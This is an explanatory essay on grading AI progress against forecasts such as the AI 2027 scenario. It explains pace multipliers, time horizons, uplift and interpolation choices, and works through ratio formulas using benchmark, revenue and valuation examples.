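# Measuring AI progress against forecasts: pace ratios, what they capture, and how to read them with uncertainty

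## What it means to say that AI is at 65% of the predicted pace

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the pace that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had predicted ten months earlier in their scenario *AI 2027* (2025). The two teams overlap, so the forecasters were grading themselves. By April the figure had reached the business press, where Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) presented it as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) at two-thirds of the expected pace. But the graders had averaged only test scores, revenue, computing power and a few other quantities they could measure.

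A reader could take the 65% to mean that AI had reached 65% of the capability predicted for that date, or that it had made 65% of the improvement predicted between the scenario's start and that date. It could also mean that AI was following the predicted course at 65% of the predicted speed, taking about eighteen months to cover what the scenario covers in twelve.

The 65% figure refers to speed. It is a pace multiplier of 0.65x, on a scale where 1x is on pace with the scenario, 2x is twice as fast and 0.5x is half as fast.

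People confuse these readings. The same grading included a figure of 17% for AI's speed-up of AI research, and a writer at the blog Second Thoughts took it to mean that the speed-up was at 17% of its predicted level. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, corrected this in the comments. The figure was a pace, and it was so low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in April 2025. Lifland's correction was itself slightly wrong, because he described the figure as progress "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a pace of 83%.

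In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the AI 2027 scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the AI Futures Project's figure rose from 65% to about 75%, within a range of 70–90%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's own acceleration of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The 65% and 75% figures average many quantities over the months since the scenario was published, while the November statement places a single quantity on the scenario's calendar.

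### The scenario

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published an earlier scenario in 2021 that covered the years to 2026, and much of it held up well. He worked on AI 2027 with Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record, and with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. They published it on 3 April 2025.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, though its coding agents begin to change programming. OpenBrain then concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Each model helps to build the next, and in March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. After that, progress becomes too fast for the human researchers to keep up with.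 Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. At publication, 2027 was the authors' single most likely date, though their medians were later.

What makes the scenario useful for measurement is the numbers, many of them in footnotes. The authors complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and tried to write something that others could check years later. These are some of the figures they committed to:

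| Date in the scenario | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software; 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer use |
| Early 2026 | Algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it; $1 trillion valuation for OpenBrain |
| End of 2026 | $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation for the leading company |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder; algorithmic progress 4 times as fast |
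| June 2027 | Algorithmic progress 10 times as fast |
| September 2027 | Algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast |

The upper and lower halves of the table rest on different reasoning. *AI 2027* bases its figures for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, the forecast depends mainly on AI's effect on AI research, and *AI 2027* says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it describes.

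An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands for AI progress, and its reference path is its predicted course over time. Every pace figure requires a reference path, which also allows the comparison to be expressed in months, as a lag or a lead. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, a lag of four months. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, estimated that actual progress was roughly one month behind the scenario's August 2025 predictions as a whole.

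A pace multiplier measures how fast AI is progressing relative to the forecast, while a lag measures how far behind the forecast it is. Converting between them requires a starting date. At a steady 0.65x, progress is about four months behind the predicted path after one year and more than eight months behind after two, so the lag can grow even when the pace hasn't changed.

### What the indicators measure

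The simplest indicator is a benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right. On OSWorld, for instance, a typical skilled person who is not an expert scores about 70%. Benchmark scores can't show a long-term trend, however, because each test is useful only for a short time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models soon ace a new test and researchers then write a harder one, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones.

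METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised the time horizon to get round this. It puts every task on one scale, the time a skilled human needs to finish it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. People do the tasks against the clock, each model attempts each task around eight times, and a logistic curve then relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write that curve is

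p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve stands at 0.8. On this scale GPT-2, from 2019, comes out at about two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at about fifty minutes, both at 50%. METR has kept extending the test, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks.

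The term "time horizon" can mislead people, because a two-hour time horizon does not mean that an AI can work alone for two hours, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also thinks its estimates of how long tasks take humans are probably too high, because its testers know less about each task than professionals know about their own work. Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the benchmark figures with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in that messier work, and that the gap is growing. If that is right, time horizons can keep pace with AI 2027 while the usefulness they are meant to indicate falls behind.

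Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a stated kind of work, and it varies with the kind of work. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder in March 2027, each running at 30 times human speed. Its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because coding is one part of research and experiments still need computing power. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress in June 2027 amounts to about fivefold overall. Outside the scenario, a survey of Anthropic's technical staff gave a median coding uplift of 2x, from which the AI Futures Project inferred an uplift well below 2x for software research and development as a whole. Lifland calls such numbers educated guesses, since nobody can observe them directly.

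Some indicators try to measure general capability with one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it fits to many benchmarks at once, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. The statistical method comes from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies it to a mathematics index on a comparable scale. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each question j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, which is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The predicted chance of a correct answer is σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in the time-horizon curve. This puts a weak model's results on easy questions and a strong model's results on hard ones on the same scale. Epoch AI set that scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Because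 the zero is arbitrary, as in degrees Celsius, 65% of a predicted rise in ECI is meaningful but 65% of an ECI score is not.

Effective compute starts from the inputs instead. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁷ for the scenario's Agent-1. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. If they halve the number needed, a training run of the same size counts as twice as much effective compute. Judging whether two models have the same capability requires another measure, such as the ECI. The AI Futures Project now has doubts about effective compute too, and calls the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

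Revenue and valuation are easier to measure. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of sales scaled up to a year, and valuation is what the whole company is worth at the price investors pay for its shares. OpenAI ended 2025 at about $20 billion in annualised revenue, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Both indicators reflect what people will pay for AI, but they also depend on things other than capability. For example, revenue depends on how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and research.

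### Forecasts that can serve as the path

A scenario such as AI 2027 is only one source of reference paths. Its advantage is that its predictions fit together: revenue pays for the datacentres, the datacentres are used to train the models, and the models speed up research. But a scenario describes only one course of events, so its authors had to choose a single value for each date even where they were very unsure.

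A forecasting model produces many possible paths because researchers run it repeatedly, using a range of values for each assumption. To get a single predicted path, they pick a central one. For the time horizon, the AI Futures Project took a central path among the runs of its April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. Selecting runs by that date makes the path match the scenario's speed, regardless of which arrival dates were most likely across all the model's runs.

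Extrapolating a trend requires only past data and a curve, so the forecast depends mostly on which data are used. METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months over 2019–2025, but every four months from 2024 onward. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 11 and the faster one by 64. The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. Epoch AI tried eight shapes on four measures of capability, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for models that reason step by step before answering. Anyone who had extended the older line would have predicted capabilities well below those of later models.

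The predicted path can also come from a survey, which combines forecasts from many people. In the AI 2025 forecasting survey, respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, and the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies, predicting about half of what the companies earned. A survey's median is the answer with half of the respondents above it and half below. The organisers calculate it separately for each question, so the medians together may describe a future that no respondent expected.

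### Why forecasters compute a pace, and how

One purpose of a pace figure is to judge forecasters, who are usually judged prediction by prediction. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), for example, reviews another well-known AI forecast and marks its claims "Wrong", "Open" or "Pending". Such verdicts barely distinguish an event that comes two months late from one that never comes. A pace figure shows the difference, and it allows some judgement before the big predictions fall due.

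The other purpose is to revise the forecast, and this is the one the AI Futures Project stresses. It treats grading as an extra way of estimating when major milestones will arrive, alongside its models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down a detailed, concrete path for how the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on that path or heading somewhere else. If they are roughly on it, estimate how fast reality is moving relative to it.
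4. Make the forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

The third step assumes that events are following the scenario's path, since a speed along that path is meaningless otherwise. In the scenario, China's leadership begins to nationalise the country's AI research in mid-2026, but in August 2026 the authors judged that this had apparently not happened. It would be odd to call that 0% of the predicted pace, since events may have taken a different path. The authors describe such cases in words and leave them out of the percentage.

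The fourth step is to assume that the measured speed will carry over to the rest of the path. A commenter at Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 tells two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous jump, and that success with the first is no evidence for the second. The objection is reasonable, because the graded predictions cover the years that AI 2027 forecast mostly by extending straight lines. But it would go too far to call the early years irrelevant, because the jump depends on coding ability and research speed-ups that should already be growing, and slow early growth in these would be evidence against it. Kokotajlo has given the method only modest weight. In August 2026, with the pace at about 75%, he moved his date for the Automated Coder forward by one month because of it. He defines the Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner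 fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

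## Choosing the predicted path and the starting point

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 1.04x the pace of one reference path and 0.66x the pace of another. Both paths were supposed to show progress at the speed of AI 2027, and both comparisons used the same measurements. Only the choice of path determined whether progress appeared to be on schedule or about a third too slow.

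Anyone who computes a pace ratio first has to choose a predicted path and a start date. They also have to decide what value the indicator had on that date and how to fill in the dates for which the forecaster gave no number.

### Two curves for one indicator

The 0.66x figure comes from a graph that the authors put on the AI 2027 website in April 2025. They wanted a simple curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 15% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.1 months and the third 4.3, so the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

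The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) explains that the code instead applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon. Doubling the logarithm of a number squares the number, so a time horizon measured in minutes goes from 4 to 16 and then to 256, which is two ordinary doublings followed by four. The resulting curve was too high through 2025 but about right at the start of 2027.

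For the 1.04x figure, the authors used the central run of their forecasting model that matches the scenario's speed. They also adjusted for METR's enlarged test, Time Horizon 1.1, so that the predicted path and the measurements were on the same scale.

In June 2025, a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, complained that the published graph looked like output from the forecasting model but wasn't. Kokotajlo and Alexander had compared new AI models with the curve and presented the match as early support for their forecast. Nobody noticed the coding error until the authors found it well after the critique. In their reply, they accept that they should have plotted a real model run or labelled the curve more clearly, and say Lifland had planned to do so but ran out of time. They think titotal exaggerates the damage. They had meant the graph to show roughly how capability grows in the scenario, and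 the faulty curve was higher in 2025 than the model run. New AI models would therefore have looked like stronger support for the forecast if compared with the model run.

The authors are right about the direction of the error, but that doesn't settle which curve to measure progress against. The published curve has a big advantage because readers could see it before the results came in. The authors chose the model run later, and a forecaster who chooses a path after seeing data can often find one that fits. But the model dates from April 2025, and they selected runs by the arrival date of the superhuman coder, which leaves less room for picking a flattering one.

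The curve that the authors intended to publish is also a good candidate for the predicted path, since the original graph described the 15% rule and anyone could have redrawn it correctly. That curve is somewhat higher in 2025 than the model run and well below the faulty curve, so the pace against it should fall between 0.66x and 1.04x, probably nearer the top. The 0.66x figure is the right one for judging the forecast that people saw, while 1.04x is better for judging whether AI is moving as the authors' model implied.

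Replacing the model changes the path again. The central run of the April 2025 model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The authors built a path for the model's successor by hand to match the speed of AI 2027, and it reaches about a year by the same date. Three working weeks are 120 hours and a working year is roughly 2,000, so the two paths are about four doublings apart. The gap opens late, and the authors say the newer model would have given a pace for 2025 between the two published figures. A grade of the time horizon at the end of 2026, however, needs to specify which path it uses.

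### Filling in the dates between predictions

A scenario gives numbers for a few dates, and measurements rarely fall on those dates. In AI 2027, for example, the leading company's valuation doubles from $500 billion in June 2025 to $1 trillion in April 2026, a figure Lifland gave in the comments at Second Thoughts. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October 2025, between those two dates. A straight line between the stated values gives $700 billion for that month, while exponential growth, with the same percentage increase every month, gives about $660 billion. The difference is modest because the stated values are fairly close together.

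A forecasting model can also fill the gaps. This looks more rigorous than drawing a line, but the model needs its own rules for getting from one value to another. The authors' April 2025 model started with AI research going 1.1 times as fast because of AI, and had it going 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. These are the values that three simple rules give for the halfway point:

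| Rule for filling in | Uplift halfway between 1.1x and 8.5x |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.8x |
| Exponential growth of the uplift | 3.06x |
| Exponential growth of the uplift minus 1 | 1.87x |

The published code used the second rule, but AI Futures Project explains that Lifland had intended the third. An uplift of 1x means AI contributes nothing, so only the part above 1 reflects AI's help. Lifland's intuition was that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% is about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. An uplift of 2x measured at the halfway point would have been ahead of the path he intended and far behind the path in the code.

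A plot by titotal showed the problem by extending the model's curve into the past. The uplift fell below 1x, which would mean that earlier AI systems had slowed research compared with having no AI. The authors knew of no such slowdown, and their own estimates for the past were different. Extending a path backwards is an easy check, though a good fit can be luck. The authors admit that their corrected time-horizon curve fits the past partly by chance, because they did not run this check before publishing.

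In the model, "halfway" means halfway in effective compute. AI reaches that point after the calendar midpoint because progress speeds up along the way. Applying the same rule by date would give a different path between the same two values.

Correcting the rule moved the model's median date for the superhuman coder back by nine months. In the rebuilt version, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the uplift at intermediate stages is lower still. The project attributes about half of the difference between the old and new values to the coding error and the other half to the rule it had intended, which was more optimistic about early speed-ups than the new model is.

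### Rebuilding a path from an end date

Some forecasters give only a destination. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made some predictions about how much code AI would write, but Anthropic had published little else about the stages in between. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructed them in late 2025 so that people could test the forecast before it fell due. The result is in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

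Greenblatt compressed the course of events in AI 2027. The scenario has no milestone called powerful AI, so he placed it halfway between two of the scenario's milestones, the superhuman AI researcher and the more capable superhuman remote worker. That midpoint falls in September 2027 in the scenario. He then judged that AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, at the level it had predicted for June 2025.

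The scenario takes 27 months to go from June 2025 to September 2027. Greenblatt read Anthropic's forecast as the start of March 2027, which left only 17 months from October 2025. The compression factor is therefore

17 / 27 ≈ 0.63

and he rounded it to 60%. The superhuman coder comes six months before powerful AI in the scenario, so on the compressed path it comes about three and a half months before. Greenblatt filled in the earlier stages by judgement, on the assumption that progress would accelerate:

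| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | Half of engineering tasks that take a person 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Most tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | No figure in the dated description | Virtually all research engineering |
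| March 2027 | No figure in the dated description | Powerful AI |

He also drew his own, slower forecast for comparison and started both paths at a time horizon of 1.5 hours. He suspected the true value was a bit lower, but with a common start, the gap between the paths reflects only their different speeds.

The four-month lag is a rough judgement, and *Checking in on AI-2027* had put the lag in August 2025 at about one month. If one month is right, AI had reached the scenario's September 2025, and the remaining 24 months of the scenario have to fit into 17, a factor of 0.71. Using the smaller lag changes little near the end of the path, because the end date is fixed. The superhuman coder would arrive only about two weeks earlier. The effect on the first few months is larger, because a smaller lag puts AI further along the scenario at the start.

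Borrowing the path's shape from the scenario is a bigger weakness. Greenblatt argues that AI would very likely have to speed up AI research, as it does in the scenario, for powerful AI to arrive so soon. He also assumes that Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress. Someone who expected a sudden breakthrough could accept the end date but reject every stage before it. Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was, because its statements ranged from "we expect" to "could". He settled on about 50%, so the path is roughly a median forecast, with a substantial chance of faster progress. If AI falls behind the rebuilt path, either Anthropic's date or the shape Greenblatt gave the path may be wrong.

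### The starting date and the starting value

The natural start date is 3 April 2025, the day the scenario came out. The end date is easier to get wrong. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's February grading, Kokotajlo gave the cutoff as exactly the end of 2025. Lifland later said the uplift figure used his best guess for February 2026. Two extra months matter when the whole period is only nine months long.

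Small errors in the starting value can matter even more. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. The actual gain was 2.5 points out of a predicted 13, or 19%. If the scenario had started from 70%, the same score would have been a gain of 4.5 points out of 15, or 30%.

The starting value also explains the uplift figure of 17%, which the writer at Second Thoughts had mistaken for a level. Kokotajlo replied that the slope was similar to what the authors had expected but "the whole line is shifted down". They wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools, and their estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high. They later estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the year. Lifland added that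 the calculation used the unrevised estimate for April 2025.

The authors' description of the calculation shows that the number is a pace of 0.17x, measured from a starting value they no longer believed. If uplift at the end was about equal to the original starting value, the increase measured from that value is close to zero. This fits a pace of 0.17x and rules out the 0.83x implied by Lifland's phrase "17% slower". A level of 17% would make little sense either, because the scenario has algorithmic progress going 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and 17% of 1.5x would mean that AI had cut the speed to about a quarter.

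An example with invented numbers shows how an indicator can be nearly on trend and still get a low grade. A forecaster thinks uplift is 1.20x today and predicts a steady rise to 1.44x in nine months, an increase of 0.24. Nine months later, uplift is 1.24x, so it seems to have risen by only 0.04, or 17% of the predicted increase. Better evidence then shows that uplift was 1.02x at the start, so the true increase was 0.22, or 92% of the predicted increase.

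After nine months the indicator is at 1.24x, which the predicted path passes after six weeks, so it is still seven and a half months behind. But it was already almost seven months behind on the first day, and it has lost less than a month since. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, it made a similar point about the real uplift figure, saying that reality was behind schedule but that "pace" was not a natural way to describe it. A forecaster who understands this adds a delay of several months to the rest of the path, rather than taking 0.17x at face value and stretching it to about six times its length.

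The distortion shrinks as time passes. If uplift in the example keeps growing at the same speed for three years, its pace measured from the wrong start rises from 17% to 73%. Part of a rise between two gradings can therefore come from the shrinking effect of an old error. A change of method can also affect the measured pace. In February the authors compared a single uplift estimate with both of the scenario's predictions, but in August they made separate estimates for public AI models and for those used inside the companies.

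Correcting the start takes more care when the path accelerates. In one version of the authors' time-horizon model, each doubling takes a fixed fraction d of the time that the previous one took. If the first doubling takes t₁, then n doublings take

t₁(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = t₁(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

For d below 1, this total never exceeds t₁ / (1 − d), however many doublings there are. With a first doubling of five months and d = 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. As titotal pointed out, this result doesn't depend on the starting time horizon, so an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite time horizon on the same date as one that started at 15 minutes.

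In reply, the AI Futures Project argued that anyone who lowers the starting value should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard it is to double the time horizon depends on how capable the AI already is. This shifts the whole curve to the right. If the true starting value was 7.5 minutes instead of 15, the AI needs one extra doubling, which takes 5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months and delays everything after it by the same amount. Changing only the starting value would omit this delay and leave the end date unchanged.

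### Rules for fixing the path and the start

- Archive the path as a list of dates and values, together with any code and the rule for filling gaps. Even the authors of AI 2027 have given different figures for the same prediction. The February grading has the leading company worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026, while Lifland later put the scenario's figure for December at $3 trillion.
- Date the path, the starting values and the last measurement. If a corrected path replaces the original, keep both on display. The AI Futures Project did this with its time-horizon graph, adding the model runs and leaving the faulty curve in place.
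- Report the pace from the original start and from the corrected one. In the invented example these are 17% and 92%. The 17% shows how the forecast did as published, including its mistake about the present, and the 92% shows how fast the indicator really moved.

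## Computing the ratio: level, gain, time and growth rate

The AI 2027 scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, which is 88% of the predicted score but only 19% of the predicted gain. The same data can therefore look like a near miss or a failure, depending on whether the ratio compares levels or gains.

### The formulas

Let f(t) be the predicted path, t₀ the start date and y₀ the indicator's value on that date. At a later date T, the indicator's observed value is y. Let s be the date on which the path reaches y, so that f(s) = y.

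| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Level ratio | y / f(T) | Today's value with the value predicted for today |
| Gain ratio | (y − y₀) / (f(T) − y₀) | The rise since the start with the predicted rise |
| Time ratio | (s − t₀) / (T − t₀) | The time the path needed to reach today's value with the time that has passed |
| Rate ratio | h / g | The observed growth rate h with the predicted growth rate g |
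| Lag | T − s | Today's date with the date on the path (a negative lag is a lead) |

The average growth rate over the period is h = ln(y / y₀) / (T − t₀) for the indicator and g = ln(f(T) / f(t₀)) / (T − t₀) for the path, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The time ratio is the closest match to a pace multiplier. If the path needed six months to reach today's value and twelve months have passed, the pace is 0.5x. The lag follows from it:

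lag = (1 − time ratio) × (T − t₀)

The level ratio is a poor guide to speed because it includes everything AI could already do at the start. If SWE-bench scores had stayed at the starting 72%, the level ratio would still have been 72/85 = 0.85. The actual ratio was 0.88, which is much closer to 0.85 (no progress) than to 1 (on pace).

### When the ratios agree

Suppose the path grows exponentially at the rate g, and the indicator grows at the rate h from the same starting value:

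f(t) = y₀e^(g(t − t₀)) and y = y₀e^(h(T − t₀))

The rate ratio is h/g. To find the time ratio, set f(s) equal to y. The exponents must match, so g(s − t₀) = h(T − t₀), and dividing gives (s − t₀)/(T − t₀) = h/g. The gain ratio gives the same answer if it uses logarithms of the values:

ln(y / y₀) / ln(f(T) / y₀) = h(T − t₀) / g(T − t₀) = h/g

The level ratio and the ordinary gain ratio behave differently. In this example, the forecaster predicts a doubling every six months and the indicator doubles every eight:

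| | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted growth | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| Actual growth | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Level ratio | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Gain ratio | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gain ratio in logarithms, time ratio and rate ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lag | 6 months | 12 months |

The indicator grows at three-quarters of the predicted speed throughout, but its level ratio halves between the second and fourth years. Anyone who followed only the level ratio would think progress had slowed.

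The gain ratio and the time ratio no longer agree when the path curves. Consider the time-horizon curve that was meant to appear in AI 2027, where the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. It completes three doublings in 15.4 months and five in 22.3. If an indicator has doubled only three times after 22.3 months, its gain ratio in logarithms is 3/5 = 0.60, but its time ratio is 15.4/22.3 = 0.69. The time ratio is higher because the path's early doublings are its slowest, so the first three of the five take more than three-fifths of the time. If a path instead grows fastest at the start, the time ratio is lower than the gain ratio.

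On a curved path, the ratio of current growth rates depends on whether growth is compared at the same level or on the same date, so anyone reporting the ratio should state which comparison they used. If the indicator keeps following this path at 0.69 times its speed, its next doubling will take 5.3 months. The same doubling took 3.7 months on the path, which gives a rate ratio of 0.69. At today's date, however, the path is in a later doubling that takes only 2.7 months, which gives a ratio of 0.50.

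The ratios also differ when the forecaster was wrong about the starting level, as happened with the 17% figure for uplift. Suppose an indicator doubles every six months, as predicted, but started half a doubling lower than the forecaster thought. After a year, its gain ratio in logarithms and its time ratio are both 0.75, but its rate ratio, measured from the true start, is 1.

Before taking logarithms, a grader has to decide which quantity grows exponentially. For coding uplift, Lifland and colleagues assume it is uplift minus 1. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months, while uplift itself doubled about every four. Using one quantity for the forecast and the other for the observation would make the rate ratio wrong by about a factor of two.

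### Benchmark scores near a ceiling

Benchmark scores can't grow exponentially for long, because they stop at 100%. The same gain in points also removes a larger share of the remaining failures when the starting score is higher. Going from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified roughly halves the failures, from 28 to 15 per 100 tasks. Another 13 points, from 85% to 98%, would cut them from 15 to 2.

Log-odds allow for this. If a model gets a share p of tasks right, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper limit. Log-odds suit benchmark scores because time horizons and the ECI both use a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of solving a given task rise linearly with ability. A whole test mixes easy and hard tasks, so the relationship is only approximately linear for a total score.

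For SWE-bench Verified, the log-odds are 0.94 at the start, 1.07 observed and 1.73 predicted. The gain ratio is therefore

(1.07 − 0.94) / (1.73 − 0.94) ≈ 0.16

compared with 0.19 in points. The correction is small because all three scores are well below 100%. It would be much larger for a test that started at 85%, had a predicted score of 97% and reached 91%. That is half of the predicted gain in points but only a third in log-odds.

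A test's ceiling may be lower than 100% if some of its tasks are faulty. A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (July 2025) suspected that OSWorld scores might level off around 70%, because the test marks answers about changing websites against fixed solutions. A grader who believed that would replace 1 − p with 0.7 − p in the formula. But systems later scored 70% or more on a corrected version of the test, so a guessed ceiling can also be wrong.

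Slower gains near the benchmark's ceiling explain little of the SWE-bench miss. Another commenter on the July check listed the scores of successive Claude Sonnet models: 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. A straight line through these scores rises about 3.5 points a month and reaches 83% at the end of August. Extending them in log-odds, which accounts for the ceiling, gives about 81%, still far above the actual 74.5%.

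The choice of scores affects the ratio much more than the choice of scale. On the public leaderboard, the best score rose from about 65% when the scenario came out to 75% that summer, half of the gain needed to reach 85%. Anthropic also reports scores from a method in which a model makes many attempts in parallel and a second system picks one. With that method, the best Claude model rose from 70.3% to about 80%, a gain ratio of 0.66. The same prediction therefore gets a ratio of 0.19, 0.50 or 0.66 for the same summer, depending on which scores the grader uses. The starting score and the later score must both come from the same method. Comparing a starting score that used parallel attempts with a later score that didn't would make progress look slower than it was.

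Unlike the gain ratio, the time ratio doesn't depend on the scale if the whole path is known, because the path passes 74.5% on the same date whether the vertical axis shows points or log-odds. But the scenario gives only two SWE-bench values, so the grader has to draw the line between them. A straight line in points gives a time ratio of 0.19, and a straight line in log-odds gives 0.16, the same as the gain ratio on each scale.

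### Comparing values on the same date

The July check understated progress on OSWorld relative to the forecast, because it compared a July score with a prediction for the end of August. The best score had risen from 38% to 45.2%, and the scenario predicted 65%, so the gain was 7 points out of 27, or 0.27. In the comments, Lifland explained that "mid-2025" meant the end of August, and admitted that he had never made this clear. A straight line from 38% in early April to 65% at the end of August gives about 57% in mid-July. That is a predicted gain of 18.5 points, which raises the ratio to 0.39.

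Three weeks later, on 4 August, the best OSWorld score across all types of system was 60%, according to a comment quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*. The straight line also reaches 60% on that date, so the gain ratio was about 1.

The benchmark's corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, complicates this comparison. The corrections raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to 36% but lowered the score of Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent, from 38% to 31%. A grader therefore can't convert old scores to new ones by adding a fixed number of points.

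### OpenAI's valuation and revenue

Although valuation has no ceiling, real valuation data show how much the formulas can differ. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out and at $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the predicted path reached that level. With exponential interpolation, the predicted path was at about $660 billion by the end of October.

| Measure, for the end of October 2025 | Calculation | Result |
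|---|---|---|
| Level ratio | 500 / 660 | 0.76 |
| Gain ratio | 200 / 360 | 0.56 |
| Gain ratio in logarithms (and average rate ratio) | ln(500/300) / ln(660/300) | 0.65 |
| Time ratio | 2.9 months / 6.9 months | 0.42 |

The time ratio is the lowest because the predicted path is steepest at the start. The scenario's company rises in value by two-thirds in three months, then takes ten months to double. OpenAI took more than twice as long to make that first gain, but its value was moderately below the prediction in dollars once the path had flattened.

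According to Lifland, the February grading's figure for valuation was 44%. The time ratio is 0.42 if the $500 billion price dates from the end of October and 0.48 if it dates from the beginning, so the time ratio is the only formula that fits 44%.

By spring 2026, Lifland judged that valuation was about on trend, but OpenAI's growth had not necessarily sped up. A private company gets a new official price only when it sells shares, so its valuation stays flat for months and then jumps. Before the October sale, the last official price was $300 billion, which would have given a time ratio of zero. The sale raised the price to $500 billion and the ratio to between 0.42 and 0.48. The ratio then fell as time passed without a new price, reaching 0.32 by the grading's cutoff at the end of 2025.

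The next funding round shows how misleading the year-end figure would have been. OpenAI was valued at $840 billion on 27 February 2026, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's grading that cites Reuters. The forecast path passes $840 billion about two weeks earlier, so the time ratio is 0.96. If OpenAI's value grew steadily between the October sale and the February round, it was around $650–690 billion at the end of December, and its true pace at the cutoff was about 0.8. A grader can't know this at the time, but can revise the old figure after the next round, or calculate the ratio only on dates when investors have just set a price.

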